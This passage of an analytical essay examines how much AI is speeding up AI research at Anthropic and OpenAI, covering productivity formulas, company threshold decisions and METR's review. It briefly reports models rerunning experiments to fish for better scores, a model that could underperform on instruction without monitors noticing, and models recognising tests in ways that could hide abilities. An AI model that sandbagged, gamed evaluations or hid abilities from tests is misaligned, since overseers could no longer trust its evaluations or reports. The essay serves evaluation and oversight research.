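Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than a factor of 2 of the growth. AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and the newest models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so something else must explain most of the rise from 2.5 to 8. That seems right unless researchers' habits changed at the same time. Kwa concedes that researchers who are moving very fast may stop reading the code, which would let it grow longer.

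Code can also be compact and correct but have little value. Task substitution, in which people use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, adds lines without adding much research. Kwa's model partly accounts for this by valuing each additional line less than the one before. Kwa thinks low-value code would bring the uplift below 2 only if AI were speeding people up more than 20-fold on such code and the code were only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code.

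Not all of the extra work is trivial. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

People may also spend time on code that isn't worth even the little effort it takes, whereas the model assumes they divide their hours to produce the most research. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets better at coding, while the extra length of AI code should stay closer to a constant factor.

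The corrections multiply. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has almost no value, useful code has grown by a factor of 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7, and the uplift is about **1.6**. The share of time that researchers used to spend coding, which Kwa holds at one half for simplicity, matters just as much:

| Growth in useful code | Coding was 30% of the job | Coding was 50% | Coding was 70% |
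| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8× (every line counts in full) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4× (AI code 1.83 times as long) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7× (1.5 times as long, half of it worthless) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If coding took exactly a third of research time, even the full eightfold growth would give an uplift of 2. A survey of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2024 would narrow the range about as much as a study of code quality.

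### Who counts as a contributor

Anthropic's chart divides total code by the number of "active contributors", meaning everyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started merging small changes with Claude's help, they lower the average, and the growth among engineers is more than eightfold. If occasional contributors have stopped coding, the average rises even though nobody is writing more. Kwa thinks a large distortion of either kind is unlikely.

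An average can also hide very uneven growth. The essay attributes the eightfold increase to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is total output per contributor, not the median. Suppose ten researchers used to write equal amounts of code. Eight now write twice as much, and two run many agents and write 32 times as much. The average has grown eightfold, but Kwa's formula gives an uplift of √2 ≈ 1.4 for each of the eight and √32 ≈ 5.7 for each of the two. Their average uplift is therefore 2.3, rather than √8 ≈ 2.83. Some unevenness is likely, since the gains at the company that He and colleagues studied went mostly to the heaviest AI users.

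The contributors also include people who don't do research, since Anthropic's codebase includes products such as Claude Code. Kwa notes that research speeds up less if the extra code comes mostly from jobs outside research. An engineer who builds product features five times as fast may help the company a great deal without speeding up work on its next model.

### Rush's objection

Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, commented on a draft of Kwa's analysis. Rush agreed that a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible but thought that Kwa had changed their mind too much because of one number. Rush argued that no single metric will show what is going on in the early days of AI speeding up its own development. Rush also took the weaknesses more seriously than Kwa did. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, some of it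 because people are spending their time badly, only about 2.5 times as much real code remains, "and then the argument falls apart." Rush was also more suspicious than Kwa about whom the average covers.

Kwa still estimates that the uplift from coding agents alone is probably more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The disagreement is mainly about how large the corrections should be, and there isn't enough public data to settle it. An eightfold increase in code is consistent with both positions, and it doesn't show whether researcher uplift has reached 2. Even knowing the uplift wouldn't be enough to determine how much faster the company's models improve, because that also depends on chips.

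Low growth in code would be easier to interpret, because most of these errors make the count too high. In the last quarter of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, Kwa's formula would have given an uplift of about 1.6 before any correction for length or value. That would have reasonably supported a rule-out if AI was not helping much with the rest of the job. By the second quarter of 2026, the uncorrected figure was well above 2, and the case for a rule-out had to rely on the corrections.

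Anthropic has the data to estimate several of them. It could take samples of code from 2024 and 2026, have a model delete every line it can without changing what the programs do, and compare how much is left. It could also check how much of the new code is still run after a month. Finally, it could publish the growth separately for researchers and product engineers, with medians as well as averages.

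## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

If AI made everyone at a company four times as fast, the company's models would probably improve less than twice as fast. Ryan Greenblatt reaches that estimate in Redwood Research's essay on the Mythos Preview survey, using a formula that readers can check. Anthropic expects staff productivity to matter less, estimating that the fourfold uplift its staff reported would have to grow about tenfold before progress doubled. The estimates probably differ mostly over how much a shortage of chips holds back faster researchers, and there is little public data on that.

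### Why the gain shrinks

Experiments still have to wait for chips, however fast researchers set them up. Small tests don't remove the problem because, according to Anthropic, promising ideas "need to be de-risked at scale". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%.

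AI agents also run on chips, so heavier use of agents leaves fewer chips for experiments unless a company buys more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Two other limits shrink the gain. Researchers spend part of the week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and larger training runs depend more on money and chips than on how fast researchers work.

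### Greenblatt's conversion

Greenblatt starts with research speed:

*R* = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

*L* is the serial labor acceleration and *C* is the growth in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles research speed. The equation has the Cobb-Douglas form that Kwa used for code.

Overall progress then follows from Greenblatt's split of two thirds research and one third larger training runs, which keep growing at their usual rate:

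*P* = 2/3 × *R* + 1/3

If labor accelerates fourfold with no extra chips, *C* is 1 and research speed is 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14. Overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76, which Greenblatt gives as 1.75.

| Serial labor acceleration | Research speed | Overall progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
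| 12 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Overall progress speeds up less than research does once training runs are included, and the two are easy to confuse. Kwa expects Anthropic to reach its factor of 2 at a researcher uplift of about 3.5, but at that uplift research speed would double while overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast. Kwa also derives an uplift of 2.83 from the eightfold growth in code, which would make research 1.77 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

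Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too.

| Exponent on labor | Exponent on compute | Progress at a fourfold labor acceleration | Labor acceleration that doubles progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 21 |

A true fourfold acceleration would therefore be enough to double progress in the first row but far from enough in the last. Even with a perfect measurement of staff productivity, we could not determine whether progress had doubled without knowing the exponents.

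### Five times, eight times or forty times

Anthropic wrote in April that doubling progress through staff productivity would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". It had observed about 4×, which implies a threshold of about 40×. Greenblatt puts the threshold at 5.3×. By his reading, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8×.

At 40×, Greenblatt's formula gives progress 5.4 times as fast, but he trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold. Lowering the exponent on labor to 0.3 still gives progress 2.3 times as fast. Progress would be exactly twice as fast if the exponent were about 0.25, or if the exponent kept its original value and research accounted for only about 15% of AI progress instead of two thirds.

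Anthropic could also believe that labor is a poor substitute for chips. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. A CES function, the more general form that Kwa also used, drops that assumption:

*R* = (0.55 × *L*^*ρ* + 0.45)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

As before, *σ* measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is below 1, research speed has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise. Keeping Greenblatt's other numbers and changing only *σ* gives:

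| *σ* | Progress at a fourfold labor acceleration | Labor acceleration that doubles progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 14 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | No acceleration is enough |

Modest changes in *σ* cover the range from Greenblatt's estimate to Anthropic's and beyond. They hardly affect the result at 4×, which stays below 2 in every row. So Anthropic could rule out a doubling in April without its tenfold claim, unless the exponent on labor is close to 0.7. The claim matters more as uplift grows. At a true labor acceleration of 8, progress would be 2.4 times as fast with a *σ* of 1 and 1.7 times as fast with a *σ* of 0.55.

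The two sides may also mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic's claim could be reasonable if it is about survey answers and not true labor acceleration. If employees who report 4× are really 1.55 times as fast, their true acceleration has to more than triple before progress doubles, and by then their reported uplift might well have risen tenfold. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which assumption it made.

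### Data that could decide between them

A company's budget provides some evidence about the exponents. If the company spends its research money well, it will shift money between staff and chips until an extra dollar spent on either adds the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's exponent then equals its share of research spending. A company that spends 45% of its research budget on chips for experiments would have an exponent of 0.45 on compute.

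Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the exponent on labor were also a third, making researchers four times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 1.4, and doubling the pace of progress would require making them about 16 times faster. These figures fall between Greenblatt's and Anthropic's. However, the right exponent is probably higher than a third, because spending on staff reflects the value of having more people, and Greenblatt thinks faster people are much more useful than more people. Companies can also misjudge how to spend their money.

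Estimating *σ* from past data has not worked so far. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two versions of a CES function, which gave conflicting estimates. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The most direct test would be to randomly vary how much labor and computing power research teams get. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive, and suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

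The managers' answers could help estimate the exponents, but doubling researchers' speed is too small a change to reveal *σ*. It would speed up research by a factor of 1.46 with a *σ* of 1 and 1.39 with a *σ* of 0.55, and no manager could tell those apart. If researchers worked ten times as fast, the factors would be 3.5 and 2.2. Managers might notice that difference, but they would be imagining a situation none of them has experienced.

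### How long a speed-up lasts

Greenblatt's figures describe the pace right after a speed-up, and he deliberately leaves out diminishing returns. In most fields, researchers find the easier improvements first, so keeping the same pace takes more and more effort. AI seems similar. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has grown about threefold a year. Over the same period, algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability, has also grown about threefold a year.

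With those values, a one-time 2.14-fold increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms 2.14 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. That gain equals about eight months of progress at the usual rate. Once it had been realized, the pace would return to normal. To sustain a doubling of the pace, a company would need AI assistance that keeps getting better.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure AI improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and they estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents arrived. On this estimate, AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, though they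 think AI's effect on research productivity is getting stronger.

The 9% partly depends on engineers' reports of their own uplift, so it has the same weaknesses as the surveys. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) call the calibration "very loose". They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

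If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the formula for research speed would give 8^0.45 × 2 ≈ 5.1. Kwa finds it alarming that research could speed up this much before AI's own contribution reached 2. But companies have been adding chips quickly for years, and diminishing returns have absorbed much of the effect, so 5.1 overstates how much faster the models would improve.

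### Inventing a training method

If researchers keep the same mix of work, AI must speed up at least 81% of it for them to reach a labor acceleration of 5.3, because the rest can be at most 19% (1 / 5.3 ≈ 0.19). Recent tests suggest that AI still does some important steps badly.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had never seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

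GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. When scores were compared after similar amounts of time, the gain was only 15% of the human method's. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Mythos Preview had done much the same when it optimized code for Anthropic. Researchers who delegate work to such models have to check it carefully, which uses up some of the time they save.

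Coming up with the idea was only one obstacle. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had apparently memorized the human method from their training data, but neither fully matched its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

However, the human method is a demanding standard because Epoch chose a published success, which many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its own staff may have more capable help than this test indicates.

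### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less clearly defined kind of work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage for each question, plus GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

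They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering without help, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the researchers' 11 collaborators had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

The agent's judgment was much weaker. Its first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but it dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human experts later raised. In response, the agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims, and it never started over. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

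When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found most of the same problems. But they studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. The core team also discloses that it already doubted runaway self-improvement was imminent.

Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw similar weaknesses in Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly and tested its hypotheses too little.

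These results limit overall progress only if AI companies depend on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on it and how much is steady improvement on well-defined measures. Agents are already good at steady improvement, and have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. They may not need original ideas for this work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran several recent models as autonomous researchers and found that the best results came from techniques similar to those in existing papers.

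Progress of that kind can run out. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of the original, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. Even if that stage needed no computing power, the gain would be only twofold, and further progress would depend on the stage that AI can't improve.

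## Evidence used by other developers and proposals for common measures

OpenAI relied on benchmarks when it placed GPT-6 Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement in September 2026. In November it determined that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached that level. Anthropic has published staff surveys and OpenAI has published test scores, so outsiders can't easily compare how much AI has sped up research at the two companies. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that every developer could collect, and METR wants the major developers to run the same staff survey.

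### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its rule-out on five tests of research work. The test closest to everyday research uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to improve early as models get better at research, because it mostly requires searching through a lot of information.

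Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI describes this as below its indicative threshold for High, but the card's text doesn't give the threshold. With only 41 bugs, Astra's true success rate on similar bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%. If the threshold is within that range, the score is weak evidence that Astra is below it.

In the other four tests, the model has to:

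- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips;
- speed up the training of a small language model;
- improve an existing open model in five hours with one GPU;
- solve 72 machine-learning problems in the style of online competitions.

On the small language model task, the score is the share of training time the AI eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38%, training about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that the task doesn't show whether a model could design and carry out a full-scale training run. OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many of the five tests a model would have to do well on to count as High.

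OpenAI cites no staff survey, productivity trial or outside evaluator for this determination. The model works alone in all five tests, so they are a poor match for OpenAI's own definition of High, which concerns how much a model helps the company's researchers compared with a mid-career engineer working as their assistant. A model that fails to fix nine of 41 bugs might still be as useful as that assistant, because a researcher can take over when it gets stuck. But even fixing all 41 might save researchers little time if they have to check every fix.

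OpenAI uses a wider range of evidence for other risks. In biology, it has studied how much AI helps people with laboratory work, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to help set thresholds for some newer tests. Outside organizations tested Astra's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also has records of how its staff use AI. It used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and similar records could help estimate how much time Astra saves.

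OpenAI says its test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more working time might bring out further abilities. A result below the threshold therefore can't show by itself that the model is below the threshold. OpenAI would also have to argue that the gap between the result and the threshold is larger than any improvement it failed to bring out.

Using tests to rule out a capability also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra deliberately underperformed on the research tests. Still, data on daily work would be a useful check, because a model hiding its ability would also have to be less helpful to staff.

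### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. It lists the evaluations used to assess the High level separately from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results counted. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, remained below High.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as calling GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is deploying externally at the High level. This leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. Timing matters more for this threshold than for most, because a model can start speeding up a company's research as soon as its staff have access, which may be well before public release.

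Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", but doubts that its response, which included closer monitoring and alignment checks, would be enough in the situations that matter most. He also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a bigger problem for rule-outs than for crossings, because a model that recognizes a test can hide an ability but can only fake one by cheating.

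Anthropic also declared its research threshold met in November, but that threshold concerns the pace of progress, while OpenAI's High level concerns help for individual researchers.

According to Chan and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Neither Google's published share of AI-generated code nor its 2024 trial with its own engineers can show whether a current model could do this.

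### Fourteen proposed measures

Chan and colleagues want to track how much of AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. They rate how feasible each measure is and how sensitive the results would be for a company to share.

| Measure | Method | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's performance on research tasks | Benchmarks | High | Low |
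| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Randomized trial | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Experiment | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tendency to misbehave | Tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed for a given ability | Comparison of models | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Survey | High | Low |
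| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Survey | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Tracking software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Review of past output | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Incident records | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Staff records | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
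| How computing power is divided among uses | Usage records | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Accounts | High | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | List of permissions | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only benchmarks and staff surveys combine high feasibility with low sensitivity, and OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly relied on these kinds of evidence. Surveys are safe to publish partly because their answers are subjective and reveal little to competitors. Records of computing use would be much harder to dispute, which is also why companies are reluctant to share them.

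Three of the 14 measures use surveys or trials. In the trial, research tasks would be attempted by people with AI, people without it, and AI alone. If AI alone did best, that would suggest people were adding little. The researchers warn that results from different years would be hard to compare because human participants vary in skill.

For decisions such as whether to launch a large training run, the second survey would ask staff whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. This could detect effects that a productivity survey would miss, because letting AI choose which experiments get chips might save few hours but greatly affect the pace of research.

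Companies would have to collect most of this data themselves. Chan and colleagues want outside groups to design the surveys and time-tracking software, and to estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals.

### How the measures can mislead

Several of the measures can change without any automation. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on chips for research and $1 billion on everything else, so chips make up 75% of its budget. If the price of chips doubles and the company buys the same number, their share rises to 86% with no change in how anyone works. Headcount is just as ambiguous, because it should fall once AI replaces researchers but may rise before then if AI makes each researcher more valuable and the company hires more of them.

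Efficiency gains come closest to what a pace test requires, but they depend on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with a small amount of computing power and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that amount. Two companies could therefore adopt the same invention and report very different gains because one trains larger models. A company could also mistake the benefits of buying more chips for faster research.

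More broadly, the researchers worry that automation and progress may not rise together. If one step still depends on people, a company could look highly automated on most measures while its progress sped up only modestly. Automating that last step would barely change those measures but could speed up research enormously. Many of the measures also describe automation that has already happened, which leaves less time to respond.

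### One survey for every company

METR's narrower proposal is for several developers to use the questionnaire it gave to 349 technical workers, with the same three questions about value. Chan and colleagues offer sample questions on speed-ups, hours saved and whether AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, but they leave the final wording to others. That is a significant gap, given how much the wording changed the answers in METR's survey.

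Chan's version has the advantage of asking separately about coding, experiments, data analysis and other tasks. Combined with records of how people spend their time, the answers could show where AI helps, including whether it helps safety teams less than capabilities teams.

A standard would have to specify whether to use time records from before researchers had AI or current ones. Suppose researchers say that AI makes coding four times as fast and affects nothing else. If coding took half of their time before AI, the same work now takes 62.5% as long, a speed-up of 1.6. If coding takes half of their time now, this week's work would have taken 2.5 times as long without AI. Under METR's assumptions about task substitution, 1.6 is a lower bound on the uplift in value and 2.5 is an upper bound. Tracking software installed today records only current time use, so a company can calculate only the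 upper bound unless it can reconstruct how its researchers worked before they had AI.

For OpenAI's High level, a common survey could also ask researchers whether they would rather keep the model or have a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Their answers would be subjective, but they would address OpenAI's definition more directly than a debugging score does.

### What a common standard could fix

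The clearest benefit of a fixed questionnaire, given to a similar sample at regular intervals, would be a consistent series of comparable results, which Anthropic's surveys lack. Regular surveys would also make it harder to publish only flattering results, because readers would notice a missing one. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to share them voluntarily, while weak results may go unreported.

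OpenAI's debugging test is realistic because the bugs come from the company's own research, but other companies can't run it on their models. A public test allows comparison but may leak into training data. On ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score that OpenAI thinks may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled.

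Standard questions wouldn't stop people from misjudging their own productivity. If employees always overstate their speed by the same factor, repeated surveys will show the correct rate of growth, but the level will be too high. Comparing companies requires the error to be the same at each one, which is unlikely. Suppose AI makes staff at one company twice as fast, and they report this accurately because they know how often people overestimate. At another company, AI makes staff 1.5 times as fast, but they overstate this by 50% and report 2.25. The company with the smaller gain appears to be ahead.

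A common standard also would not make companies reveal what they consider secret. Industry-wide aggregates would help somewhat, but they can hide a company that is progressing much faster than the others. If three developers are progressing 1.2, 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before, the average is about 1.8, which doesn't show that one of them has tripled its pace. Aggregates also protect secrets poorly because there are so few developers. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to work out the other's.

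Existing law doesn't require common measures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which lets each company choose its own evidence. Chan and colleagues also point out that companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention, and suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect the data under a standard protocol. That would make the numbers harder to manipulate if the organizations could also check them against the company's records.

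## Anthropic's threshold decision, August to November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR then examined the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can roughly check how much faster the models are improving, but they can hardly check how much of the speedup is due to AI. On November 10 Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

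### Just below 2

The August 2026 Risk Report covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, including Mythos 5 and one it called only "Model 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's heavy internal use of its best models, with Claude writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production. Anthropic judged that its pace had not doubled, but the technology news site SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before.

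METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5% and nobody can measure acceleration nearly that precisely. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is also true of a company that has sped up by 20%, which would be in a very different position. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was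 occurring."

Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and an estimate just below 2 with errors in both directions could hardly have done that. Under the 2026 wording, a 40% chance that a model has crossed the threshold doesn't count as crossing it. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

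### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes their effort as equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

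This was more access than METR had expected, but METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split also affects the pace of progress, because a company could improve its models faster by moving chips from safety to capabilities work, without any help from AI.

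METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

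Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the subjects it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) had recommended that Anthropic report this kind of evidence rather than rely so heavily on a staff survey. By the autumn METR could see such evidence but readers still could not, and METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

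According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. Seeing it would therefore not necessarily settle the matter.

### A steeper line or a single jump

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

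A simple way to estimate such a change is to fit a line with one bend in it:

*S* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

*S* is a model's score and *t* is its date. Scores rise by *b* points a year before the bend at *t*₀, here October 2025, and by *b* + *c* points a year afterward, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*) / *b*. The recent slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so an acceleration of 1.9 implies a slope of about 15 points a year before the bend.

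The hard part is telling a steeper line from a single jump. A company might train one unusually large model, gain several points at once, and then carry on at its old pace. Suppose scores stand at 100 at the bend and have been rising by 15 points a year:

| Months after the bend | Old pace continues | One jump of 7.5 points at six months | Pace doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 107.5 | 115 | 115 |
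| 9 | 111.3 | 118.8 | 122.5 |
| 12 | 115 | 122.5 | 130 |

The jump and the doubling predict the same score at six months. Only the scores of later models can distinguish the two, and by then a developer may have several unreleased models.

In the spring, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 put Mythos Preview almost six points above the earlier trend line, but the later, smaller Opus 4.7 only about one point above it. A reader could reasonably suspect that Mythos Preview was a one-time gain from a bigger model. Mowshowitz writes that one could still make that case in November from the public models alone, but not after including the internal ones. Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

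METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as the others. Mixing internal and public release dates would distort the slope. If the model at the bend in the table were dated by a public release two months after its internal one, and the latest model by its internal release, the 30 points gained at the doubled pace would seem to have taken ten months instead of twelve, and the acceleration would come out as 2.4 instead of 2.

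Some of the extra models are also not independent evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart several ways and noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones. The pseudonymous writer takes each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

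dprkay finds that the data also fit a combination of the two stories, with a substantial jump at Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's data count against a jump alone, but they don't exclude this. The difference matters because the jump has already happened. If only the slope persists, the company's pace from here on is 1.6 times the old one and not 1.9.

### What the index leaves open

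METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how the index turns test results into points. When METR varied such choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

They can vary this much because an index of ability has no natural unit. It estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, from which models solve which tasks. Suppose a new model solves 30 tasks that its predecessor failed. A modest gain in ability could explain this if the tasks are about equally hard, but the gain must be much larger if their difficulty varies widely. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the results which slope is right. I would therefore give the confidence interval less weight than the wider range, which includes both almost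 no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

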